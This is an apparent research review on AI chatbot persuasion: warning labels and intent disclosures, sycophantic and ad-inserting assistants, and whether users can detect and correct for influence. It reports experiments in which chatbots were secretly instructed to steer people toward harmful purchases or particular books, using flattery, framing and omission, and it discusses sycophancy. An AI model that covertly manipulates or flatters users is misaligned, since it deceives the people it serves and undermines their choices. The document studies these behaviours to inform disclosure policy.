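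Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot about politics. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which relied on either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 subjects, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. An extra group in the second experiment saw the general warning and then a specific one stating which side the AI had been instructed to argue.

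The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, except for people near the middle of the scale, for whom Orchinik and Rand chose its side at random. This makes the size of the shift harder to interpret, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even without persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, because this tendency affects both groups.

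In the housing experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 1.81 points (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the specific warning reduced it by 3.50 points, which narrowly reached it. These reductions are almost the same size, and Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between them. But each group had only about 400 people, and their test result implies a margin of error of roughly 3 points for the difference, so naming the direction could still help, or even hurt, by a couple of points.

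### Half of the effect, or a quarter?

Orchinik and Rand pooled the two experiments and estimated that the warnings removed 48.1% of the attitude change (interval 36.8% to 59.5%) by one calculation and 2.06 points (interval 0.73 to 3.40) by another. These estimates don't match. The pooled shift among people who saw no warning was 8.42 points, so a reduction of 2.06 points is only about a quarter of it, not nearly half.

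Orchinik and Rand calculated both figures from 32 comparisons, one for each warning on each topic or style of argument. For the percentage, they divided the reduction in each comparison by the shift in its control group and then averaged the results. For the figure in points, they averaged the reductions themselves. Both averages give more weight to precise estimates, but the two methods favour different comparisons. The housing experiment probably dominates the average in points because it spread its many participants over only two comparisons. Percentage estimates are also more precise when the control group moved a long way, because the same error in points is a smaller share of a larger shift.

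Both results can be right. Suppose a warning halves persuasion on every topic, cutting a shift of 4 points on housing to 2 and a shift of 12 points on gun control to 6. The average percentage reduction is 50% under any weighting of the topics. But if the points calculation puts nearly all the weight on housing, the average reduction is about 2 points, while the plain average of the two original shifts is 8. Dividing 2 by 8 gives a reduction of about 25%, even though the warning halved both shifts.

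If warnings remove a roughly constant share of persuasion, 48.1% is the better estimate of that share. The 2.06 points are few because they are about half of a small shift. The quarter is the least certain of these numbers, because attitudes moved so differently from topic to topic that the interval around 8.42 runs from 0.50 to 16.34. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the percentage between topics, but their second experiment had fewer than 30 people per group on each topic, so they had little chance of detecting any.

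They also asked people before and after the chat how much they trusted generative AI in general. The warnings lowered trust by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, but the data were consistent with a fall of up to 2.35 points. A warning that alleges political bias may lower trust more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, and their trust in AI chatbots fell by a tenth of a standard deviation.

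### What the notices add

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr attribute the different effects of their two notices to what people already knew. Almost everybody could tell that the chatbot was an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Far fewer could have known that it had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and to hide that it was doing so. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, in which people start to cope with an influence attempt once they recognize it.

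An older experiment with children supports this explanation. In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016) showed 159 Dutch children aged eight to ten a commercial for Nutella. Before the commercial, a cartoon monster told some of them that commercials want you to like and buy their products, and told others that commercials are not always fair and sometimes tell untruths. Only the second warning made the children more sceptical and less keen on Nutella. Most children of that age already know that advertisements are meant to sell things, just as most adults can recognise a chatbot.

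But the children's result also suggests a rival explanation, that harsh words work better than neutral ones. The general warning in the American experiments used the word "manipulate" and described AI answers as possibly biased, and the British card revealed a secret instruction. Either could have made people sceptical through its tone as much as its content. Nobody has yet compared disclosures of intent in friendly and hostile language.

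People in the control groups already knew something about the chatbot's purpose. In the British experiment, they scored about 4.6 out of 7 for persuasion knowledge, above the middle of the scale, so many had noticed that the chatbot was arguing for something. A notice could still help them by bringing the motive to mind at the right moment, as a reminder did for Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers. This would explain why the general warning worked about as well as the specific one. When a chatbot spends three rounds arguing for the death penalty, people who are looking for one-sidedness can easily tell which way it is trying to persuade them.

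If that is right, a general warning should work less well when the influence is harder to see than an argument. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. A banner warning that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong" made people trust it less and see it as less objective, as did a version that also mentioned harm to relationships. But neither warning reliably made people less convinced that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

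The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect they cared about, and the two warnings could have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by as much as 0.19 or 0.20. Even that would be less than the 0.25 reduction in persuasion from the intent disclosure in the British experiment. The warnings may have had less effect because a chatbot that reassures people after a quarrel makes few claims they could dispute, and they may not want to dispute them.

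Warnings also failed with a writing assistant. The abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the AI's position, and warning them about the bias beforehand or afterward did not reduce the effect. Here too, people had no opposing canvasser to argue with.

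### Changed minds or changed answers

The persuasion experiments mostly relied on asking people for their opinion before and after the conversation, and a notice might change the second answer without changing the opinion. Suppose a woman rates a policy at 40, reads that the chatbot has instructions to change her mind, and talks to it until her real opinion is 55. She remembers her first answer and doesn't like to admit that the chatbot succeeded, so she answers 45. She may also answer lower because she guesses that the researchers hope the notice will protect her. The notice would then appear to have removed two-thirds of the persuasion when it had removed none.

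A choice with consequences is a better test than a rating, because people who misreport their views may then bring about an outcome they don't want. In the housing experiment, participants decided which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation: Right to the City, which works against gentrification, or Smart Growth America, which supports zoning reform. However, Orchinik and Rand scored this choice as 0 or 100, averaged it with four ratings of housing policy, and published only the effect on the average. The reduction of 1.81 points in that average could have come entirely from the four ratings, if each fell by about 2.3 points, with no change in the donations. Including the donation choice makes the outcome as a whole a little more credible, but the published result can't show whether the warning changed what people did.

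Some of the other evidence suggests that the warnings change more than what people report. People who read the British intent disclosure disagreed more during the chat, before they rated the policy again, although a person can also argue for show. If warned people automatically gave answers that made them look independent, the warnings about the writing assistant should have seemed to work, but they didn't. The failure of the warnings about flattery is weaker evidence, because people can insist they were right in a quarrel without admitting that a chatbot persuaded them. Misreporting probably explains part of the reduction in the persuasion experiments, but it's unlikely to explain persuasion falling by half.

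Even an honest change of opinion may not carry over to action. In two experiments with 14,779 people, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions and give money to the groups behind them. In the second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Across the different models and strategies, though, the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither of them significant. (With only 15 and 8 conditions to compare, a moderate correlation could have escaped notice.)

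The prompt that filled a conversation with information was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same kind of prompt, so they tested their notice on a style of persuasion that mainly changes opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that chatbots won most of their extra signatures from people who already sympathised with the cause. Someone who supports nuclear disarmament and sees that a chatbot has instructions to promote it might well approve and sign. None of these experiments tested an intent disclosure on petitions or donations by themselves, which would be the obvious next experiment.

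### From an experiment to a rule

The British intent disclosure told people the chatbot's goal, the position it favoured, its methods and its instruction to conceal all this. The experiment measured the effect of the whole disclosure, so it can't show which part mattered. The secrecy may have accounted for much of the effect, since people tend to mind a hidden motive more than an open one. But the American warnings never mentioned a secret instruction and removed a similar share of the attitude change. The comparison is loose, because the countries, models and topics all differed, but it suggests that a shorter notice might be enough. It would also be easier to read than a card that quotes from the chatbot's instructions.

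Participants also saw their notice only once, in a paid survey that kept them on the page. People who see a notice repeatedly could stop noticing it (banner blindness), and the effect of sponsored-content disclosures on attitudes to brands has also shrunk over the years. But people outside a survey can close the chat, and the experiments could barely measure that kind of resistance. Only five of the 1,025 people who reached one of the British cards abandoned the survey while the card was on the screen.

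The most serious practical problem with intent disclosures is that they depend on the honesty of whoever deploys the chatbot. A company can describe a sales assistant as a guide to mortgages, leaving a user who trusts the description worse off than one who was given none. General warnings from a school or regulator and live alerts from independent software avoid this problem because they don't need the deployer's cooperation, but neither can reliably reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that intent disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

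They suggest borrowing from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. It requires a political advertisement to carry a prominent label that identifies it as one and names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. Where relevant, the label must also name the election, referendum or legislation concerned and state whether the advertiser targeted people using personal data. A longer notice gives how much was spent and where the money came from. If the advertisement is targeted online, the viewer must be able to find out which groups it was aimed at, why, and whether an AI system helped to choose them.

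The law also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of what they declare and requires publishers to keep their notices for seven years. If a publisher finds that the information is incomplete or wrong and can't get it corrected promptly, it must not run the advertisement. Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover.

For a chatbot, the same approach would require a party or pressure group to state who is behind the conversation, what position the chatbot is instructed to promote, and whether it is using personal information about the user. Regulators could ask for the instructions and compare them with the notice. That may be easier than checking conversations, because each user's conversation is different while the instructions can stay the same.

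The label on a political advertisement, however, shows who is paying, while the British card described what the chatbot would try to do and didn't name a sponsor, so the experiment is not evidence for the advertising label as it stands. The advertising law also relies on publishers to check sponsors, and a campaign that runs a chatbot on its own website has no separate publisher to refuse it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the law doesn't govern AI chatbots. A court might disagree, at least about a party's own chatbot, because the law's definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means". The definition would not cover an assistant that nudges people toward a particular mortgage lender, since that has nothing to do with an election or a law.

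### The cost to honest campaigns

Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them weakens good arguments along with bad ones. In the British experiment, an automated fact-check judged 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims to be accurate. The claims were one-sided, but people who discounted them were mostly discounting true statements. Nobody can tell whether a rise of 6.3 points was closer to a sound judgment than a rise of 12.6 without knowing what people would have thought after a balanced account of each policy.

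The harm is clearer when the chatbot is correcting a mistake. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. The correction was 28% weaker when people had first read that ChatGPT was trained on sources favouring the other party and seen a picture of its maker's chief executive with one of that party's leaders. Among those who had held the belief strongly, the share who abandoned it fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw this warning also wrote and argued more, much as the British participants did after reading the intent disclosure. Whether that looks like healthy scrutiny or stubbornness depends on whether the persuader is misleading people.

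People who saw the British intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more willing to see it penalised, while the AI label had no such effect. A health service that uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination could lose some persuasive power and public goodwill by disclosing its intent. It might lose less than the campaign in the experiment, because it would not need to tell its chatbot to hide the goal and so would have no secret instruction to disclose. But if disclosure is voluntary, only the honest campaign takes these losses, and a rival that does not disclose its chatbot's instructions keeps the full 12.6 points.

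## Why influence from a helpful assistant is hard to recognise

Most adults can spot persuasion where they expect it, such as in a car showroom or an election leaflet. They have less reason to look for it in an assistant's answer, particularly if nobody has disclosed its instructions.

### How an assistant differs from a salesperson

Suppose a woman wants a fitness tracker. In a shop, a man with a name badge walks up to her and praises the latest model. She knows before he speaks that he is there to sell, so she can see a motive for his praise. Campbell and Kirmani found that busy customers were easier to fool when the seller's motive came less readily to mind. At home, she puts the same question to an AI assistant. The word "assistant" suggests something that works for her, and if a company were paying for recommendations, she would not see it.

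She also started the exchange herself, by typing a question she wanted answered, so whatever comes back looks like a response to her need. She didn't get the kind of warning people get when a salesperson approaches them or a canvasser knocks on their door.

A helpful assistant's influence is mixed with real help. The assistant may correctly explain how heart-rate sensors work and compare the battery lives of fitness trackers, but list one tracker first and leave out a cheaper one. Every sentence can be true, and the omission is easy to miss.

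Finally, an AI may not seem to want anything. People who would wonder what a salesman gets out of a sale may never think to ask the same question about software.

These points make up what may be called the assistant-role hypothesis: people are less likely to recognise influence when it comes from an AI they see as an assistant than when the same words come from an AI they see as a seller. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, raise a similar worry and propose that people think of chatbots as "highly skilled salespeople" who work for the organisation that deploys them. They attribute trust in chatbots to fluent language, apparent empathy, quick and consistent replies, and convenience, none of which shows whose interests a chatbot serves. But they argue for this view without testing it in an experiment, and they go too far in claiming that the goals of chatbots rarely match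 the well-being of users, since a company often benefits from giving people good answers.

Philosophers often define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether the hidden part has to be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was generated. An authorship label reveals only how the message was generated, while an intent disclosure reveals the intended outcome. Neither shows the user which sentence or omission is influencing them.

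### Whether an AI seems to have motives

Before ChatGPT existed, the consumer researchers Kim and Duhachek (2020) proposed in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* that people see artificial agents as having no goals or intentions of their own, and so think about how an agent does its job rather than why. If so, an AI should persuade better with concrete messages about how to do something than with abstract ones about why to do it.

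Their studies, with 1,668 participants in all, supported this. Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* describes one in which people browsed a website where either an artificial or a human doctor recommended sunscreen. The artificial doctor persuaded people better with concrete arguments than with abstract ones, while the type of argument made no difference for the human doctor.

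The result bears on persuasion knowledge because customers come to see a motive by asking why they are being told something. This suggests that people who seldom ask why an AI does anything will seldom see a motive behind its advice, but the experiments did not test this. They measured whether people followed the advice, and there was no hidden sponsor to discover.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, compared how people respond to offers from an AI and from a human representative. People responded better to a worse-than-expected offer if it came from an AI, and to a better-than-expected offer if it came from a human. The researchers' explanation is that people see an AI as neither selfish nor kind, so they don't resent it for a bad offer or give it credit for a good one. The paper's example is a passenger who takes an Uber into town and finds that the ride home costs three times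 as much. The researchers call consumers' forgiving reaction to an AI's bad offers a "blind spot".

Pricing software may have no selfish feelings, but the company that runs it wants to make money whether a program or a person quotes the fare. Customers who forgive a fare because software quoted it seem to be judging the software's character, when the motive that matters is the company's. In terms of the persuasion knowledge model, they have applied their agent knowledge to the software instead of the company.

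These findings may not carry over fully to today's chatbots. Kim and Duhachek found that their effect depended on whether the artificial agent could learn from its environment, because people don't ordinarily expect machines to learn. According to the University of Technology Sydney, where Kim works, when an AI had human-like features or a human name, people were also less willing to accept unfair offers from it, felt more judged, and disclosed less. A chatbot that converses fluently and remembers what people told it could therefore seem to have more intentions than an artificial doctor did in 2020, which should make people a little more suspicious of it.

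Gulati and Oliver suggest that companies may avoid giving chatbots faces for a related reason, since a face could make users feel less anonymous and less inclined to accept guidance. This is speculation, but it fits the finding about feeling judged. People may be least guarded when a chatbot is just a plain text box.

### Good ratings for bad advice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an assistant that seems ordinary has a hidden goal. They told 233 people that the study was about personalised AI help with decisions, and each talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o.

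About half the participants considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The rest considered personal problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. In the tracker case, an imaginary iPhone owner had $150 to spend. The good option cost $140 and had 6,500 reviews. The harmful options were a $130 pre-order with no reviews, an over-budget $160 model, and a cheap tracker that required a monthly subscription for its extra features.

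People rated the four options from 1 to 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version of the chatbot had instructions to help the user. The second version had a hidden goal, set by a scoring system that gave it 100 points for moving the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful one, and nothing for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

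Sabour and colleagues treated the option each person rated highest as that person's choice. The table shows how choices changed and what people wrote about the chatbot afterwards.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved toward the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
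| Mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Personal problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved toward the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the chatbot helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

(One version of the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for harmful switches in purchases with the hidden-goal and neutral chatbots. The results section gives the figures in the table, and only these add up to 100% with the other possible outcomes.)

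The chatbot's hidden goal more than doubled harmful switches in purchases and more than tripled them in personal problems, yet at least three-quarters of people in every group found the chatbot helpful. The percentages imply that only about 15% of the people who talked to a manipulative version (23 of 154) mentioned signs of influence. One of the 79 people who talked to the neutral version also did, so people who voiced a suspicion were nearly always right.

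The 15% is better read as a minimum, because Sabour and colleagues never asked participants whether the chatbot had a motive. They asked for overall impressions and then searched the answers for remarks such as "the chatbot seemed to have an ulterior motive". A person who had doubts but wrote about the chatbot's speed would count as unaware. Sabour and colleagues also take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware. That goes further than the data, because somebody can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he wants the commission.

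Giving the chatbot a list of tactics hardly changed how many people made harmful choices, but it may have made the influence easier to notice. In purchases, 28.9% of people mentioned the influence when the chatbot had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the goal. With 38 people in each group, that difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, it suggests that people recognise persuasion by its familiar signs and miss it when a chatbot gives slanted advice without them.

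Even with the list, the chatbot seldom used the tactics people know from pushy salespeople. Of its replies about purchases, 3.0% created urgency and 2.4% used guilt. It more often linked the option to pleasant feelings (29.8%) or drew attention away from a drawback (23.1%). To a customer, the first can look like ordinary friendliness and the second like a change of subject.

Participants were choosing for an imaginary person, so a bad tracker had no consequences for them, and they may have deferred to the chatbot more readily than they would with their own money. Moves from one harmful option to another also counted as harmful switches, which helps explain why there were so many with the neutral chatbot. The experiment shows that an assistant can influence people without their mentioning it, but because all 233 participants met the chatbot as an assistant, it can't show that the role was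 why they didn't mention it.

In a far larger study, Kachra, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. When they instructed the model to manipulate, it could change both beliefs and behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026), reporting on the same research, adds that the model was least effective on health and that success in one area didn't predict success in another. The percentages for fitness trackers are therefore a poor guide to AI influence in medicine or politics.

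### Advertisements inside answers

A hidden goal need not be harmful, and the most common commercial example is an advertisement. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked products into its answers. The system assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics, picked one of ten products for that topic at random, and had the model mention it where it fitted. It also tailored the advertising to people based on what they had typed. The researchers divided 179 people between a chatbot without advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements, and one with the same kind of advertisements and a disclosure in the corner of the screen.

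People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and more helpful than answers without advertisements. This is surprising, because the advertising made the model roughly 2% worse on some standard tests, and the product it promoted was chosen at random from ten. The ratings may have been higher because naming a product makes an answer more specific. Someone planning a trip to Seoul may find the name of a tour company more useful than a suggestion to look for a tour, whether or not the company is any good.

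The disclosure helped only some people. In the labelled group, 49.15% noticed no advertisements, which would be 29 of 59 people. With a group that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 62%. People also tended to notice the chatbot mentioning products without thinking of the mentions as advertising. This failure comes earlier than the one Eisend and colleagues described for sponsored articles, where readers could recognise an advertisement and still give little thought to its purpose.

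Once the researchers revealed the advertising, participants called it manipulative, deceptive and intrusive. They evidently knew enough about advertising to object to it, but hadn't applied that knowledge to the chatbot's answers. The assistant-role hypothesis would predict this, but other explanations are possible. Few people had seen advertising inside a chatbot's answers in 2024, so the participants may not have learned to expect it. A researcher who reveals a hidden advertisement also invites people to disapprove of it.

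Some people who wanted to know more questioned the chatbot about the advertisements and tried to change their privacy settings by typing requests. Very few clicked on the disclosure. This is like asking a salesman whether he is on commission. He might answer honestly, but a customer who asks already suspects him and knows to check. A chatbot's answer depends on instructions that the user can't see, and on whether the company has given the chatbot correct information about its own advertising.

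### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

If influence from assistants is hard to see, teaching people to recognise persuasion techniques might help. This works best when honest advisers rarely use them. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (*Spontaneous Persuasion*, 2026) counted how often such techniques appear in answers from AI models that were not instructed to persuade.

The researchers took 40 questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. Five AI models answered them in simulated conversations, with an AI playing the user in 15 styles, including argumentative and emotional. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also checked the replies, including its own, against a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

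One study found at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from AI models, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The models gave logical reasons in 68.9% of their replies, while people did so in 22.6% of their comments. The models framed the subject in a particular light in 34.3% of replies, while people relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

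These figures are less alarming than they sound. The scheme counts giving logical reasons as a persuasion technique, so a teacher who explains why ice floats is using one. Reddit comments are also often short, which leaves less room for techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that the presence of a technique doesn't show that a message persuades anyone, and their simulated users had no opinions to change.

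The audit shows why spotting persuasion techniques is a poor way to detect steering. When the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible in a comparison set of conversations, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, to about 52.7% of replies. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to have instructions to persuade her or not. If she correctly notices framing in a reply, these rates justify raising her estimate only from 50% to about 61%, because models often use framing without such instructions too.

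An invitation to reflect is more informative, because the models encouraged users to think a question through in about 21.3% of ordinary replies but in only 3.7% of deliberately persuasive ones. A user who thinks there is a 50% chance that a reply is deliberately persuasive could lower her estimate to about 15% after seeing such an invitation. But the clue would be worthless if a company instructed its chatbot to add a reflective question to every reply, which it could easily do. Users also learn little from the absence of an invitation, since most ordinary replies don't contain one either.

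### Agreement that looks like objectivity

The models' techniques varied with the subject. They offered encouragement in 53.1% of their replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement can be exactly what a person needs, but it can also become flattery, which is hard to recognise as influence. People usually detect persuasion by feeling pushed toward something, and a user feels no such push from an assistant that agrees with her. She may even take its agreement as a sign that it has good judgment, since she already believes that she is right.

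In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on personal conflicts, a warning about flattery made people see a chatbot that took their side as less objective. People who weren't warned therefore thought it was more impartial than it was. Telling people that it was an AI made no detectable difference, which is a further sign that people do not automatically expect flattery from an AI.

The students who bought sunglasses, by contrast, distrusted a flattering clerk without being warned. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because a clerk's compliment helps to sell something, while a chatbot's agreement about a quarrel has no obvious commercial purpose. The company behind the chatbot still has a motive, since it benefits if people enjoy talking to it and come back, but that benefit is less direct than a sale.

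The style of an assistant's replies may also make flattery harder to recognise. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that AI models seem objective partly because they rely so heavily on reasons and evidence. A friend taking somebody's side after an argument might say "he's awful", whereas an assistant is more likely to give three reasons why the user's reaction was understandable, which sounds like a considered judgement. The audit did not test this explanation on real users, but it would explain how people can enjoy flattery without recognising it.

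### Reasons to trust an assistant

The hypothesis describes a tendency with many exceptions. Nearly three in ten shoppers volunteered a suspicion when the chatbot used manipulation tactics. About half of those shown labelled advertisements noticed them. In the British chatbot experiment, people shown no notice still scored above the midpoint of the persuasion knowledge scale, although they knew that a campaign was behind the conversation and so were aware of a motive to persuade them.

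People can also connect an AI with a profit motive once somebody points to it. Farmer and Harding (2026) found that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product an AI recommends, relative to one a human recommends. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites this finding in defence of assistants that don't try to sell. If the finding holds generally, people are able to imagine an AI serving somebody's interests. Influence is hard to recognise because nothing in an ordinary conversation brings that idea to mind.

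More broadly, Tannenbaum argues that an assistant often has nothing to hide. He examined first replies to 279 requests for recommendations, mostly about purchases, in conversations from 2023 to 2025. None of the replies contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In more recent data, GPT-5.4 used no such phrases in its replies to 221 prompts that asked for a recommendation. He concludes that general assistants behave like advisers and leave the selling to others.

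His company monitors how brands appear in AI answers, and he searched for a fairly narrow list of phrases used to close a sale. The chatbots in the tracker experiment did harm simply by making one option sound better than another, so a search for "add to cart" would have missed them. His evidence suggests that obvious undisclosed selling is rare in ordinary assistants, but we can learn little from it about subtler favouritism.

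If most assistants are honest, people who distrust all of them lose good advice. Sabour and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much. In purchases, the neutral chatbot added 0.79 points, on a ten-point scale, to the gap between people's ratings of the good option and the option that the other chatbots promoted. The chatbot with a hidden goal shifted the gap by 2.10 points in the opposite direction. People who can't tell the two apart, and must either follow all advice or ignore it all, would therefore gain by following it as long as fewer than about 27% of assistants have a hidden goal (0.27 × 2.10 ≈ 0.73 × 0.79). This assumes that the rating gap measures how well people choose.

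The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from imaginary purchases and treats a point on a rating scale as a unit of benefit. The same calculation gives about 45% for personal problems, where the neutral chatbot helped more and the manipulative one did less harm. Still, the calculation shows why Gulati and Oliver's advice to treat every chatbot as a salesperson could leave people worse off. Someone who ignores an honest assistant also buys the wrong tracker, and is unlikely to find out why.

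### Testing the role by itself

None of these experiments isolates the assistant's role. Kim and Duhachek compared an artificial doctor with a human one, and Garvey and colleagues compared an AI representative with a human one. Sabour and colleagues changed the chatbot's goal, and Tang and colleagues added advertisements and a label. Tannenbaum came closest in one respect, by instructing a model to act as either a general assistant or a sales representative in five invented shopping cases. The sales version proposed a next step in all five cases and the assistant version did so in two, while both clearly chose the correct product in three. But no customers took part, and the role changed what the model wrote.

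No published experiment appears to keep the messages the same and vary only whether people believe the AI is an assistant, a seller or a campaigner. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Participants would choose a product to buy with real money, asking the AI questions from a fixed list and receiving replies the researchers had written in advance. The introduction would describe the system as a shopping assistant, a sales representative for one of the manufacturers, or a campaigner for locally made goods. All three versions would say that the system was an AI, so that no group learned more than another about authorship.

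Half the people in each group would receive slanted replies and half balanced ones. Everyone would choose a product and write down what they had been thinking before answering questions about motives, because asking earlier would suggest the idea to them. If about 15% of people volunteer a suspicion about a slanted assistant, as in Sabour and colleagues' study, researchers would need roughly 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% for a seller. Six groups would require about 1,500 people, similar to the number in the British experiment.

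The assistant-role hypothesis predicts that people who think they are talking to an assistant will voice fewer suspicions about the slanted replies and buy the promoted product more often. If people were equally suspicious of a seller whether its replies were slanted or balanced, the role would be changing how much they trust the source without helping them recognise influence. If the descriptions made no difference, the difficulty of recognising influence would need another explanation, perhaps the usefulness of the answers or the fact that the user asked for them. Researchers could test the second of these by showing some people the same text as an unrequested message.

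Prewritten replies make the comparison clean, but a chatbot limited to them can't respond to a particular person's doubts, so it loses much of what makes it persuasive. Researchers can instead use a live chatbot that has no information about how they described it to participants, as in the British experiment. Its replies would then vary only by chance or because people who believe they are talking to a salesperson ask different questions.

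## Whether noticing influence is enough to resist it

Suppose the woman shopping for a fitness tracker does notice that the assistant keeps coming back to one model. She still has to work out how much of her liking for that model comes from the assistant and discount it by that much, which psychologists call correction. Correction is harder than noticing, and experiments with shopping assistants suggest that many people who notice the influence fail to correct for it or don't try.

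### What correction requires

To correct a biased judgment, a person must notice the bias, estimate its direction and size, and be willing and able to adjust. Suppose the woman rates the tracker 8 out of 10, thinks the assistant's praise added one point, and lowers her rating to 7. If the praise added three points, her own opinion would have been 5, so her rating is still two points too high. If it added nothing, her new rating is one point too low.

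People can correct well for an influence when someone else points it out. White, Petty and Wegener (1998), in *Flexible correction processes in social judgment*, found that a source's likability affected people's attitudes, but the effect disappeared when the researchers asked people to remove any bias from their judgments.

People correct for bias less reliably when they have to decide for themselves whether they need to. *The smell of bias* reports three studies with 333 undergraduates. Some students were told that the context had biased their judgment and asked to correct for it, and they did so in every condition. Others were told to correct if they felt something might be biasing them, and they did so when the source of the bias was obvious but not when it was subtle. A notice that a chatbot "may be biased" is closer to the second instruction, since the user still has to find the bias.

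Even people who know about a bias have difficulty judging its size. Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argues that most people imagine a biased adviser as a liar. But much bias is unintentional, so they underestimate how biased an honest adviser's recommendations can be.

Knowing the direction of the influence may not help much either. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, with cash prizes for accuracy. Before answering, each student saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that whoever suggested the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low. The answers shifted strongly toward the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. Each combination of the four kinds of notice and two kinds of suggestion had only about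 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

People who notice influence may also be unwilling to resist it, sometimes for social reasons. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes experiments in which an adviser recommended one of two dice, each with its own prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers earned a reward only if the other person chose the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people followed the advice if they hadn't been told about the reward, and 81% did if they had.

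People who read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt and would have openly denied the adviser a reward. People were less likely to follow the bad advice when they chose in private, had time to think, or got the disclosure from someone other than the adviser. A person shopping with a chatbot usually chooses in private and has no human adviser to offend, so this pressure is probably weaker.

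### Noticing the steering and following it

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on AI steering in which participants were asked directly whether they had noticed it. In the experiment, 528 people in Britain spent ten minutes with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then chose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to favour one of the novels, which they picked at random, and to do so subtly and without lying.

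People were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a novel when the assistant favoured it than when it favoured the other one. Afterwards, 61% said the assistant had tried to influence their choice, and 96.3% of them correctly named the book it favoured. Someone guessing would be wrong half the time, so the 3.7% error rate implies that about 7% of this group were guessing and that roughly 57% of all participants had recognised the steering.

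The steering also changed the choices of people who noticed it. The effect was somewhat stronger among those who did not, but the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.09).

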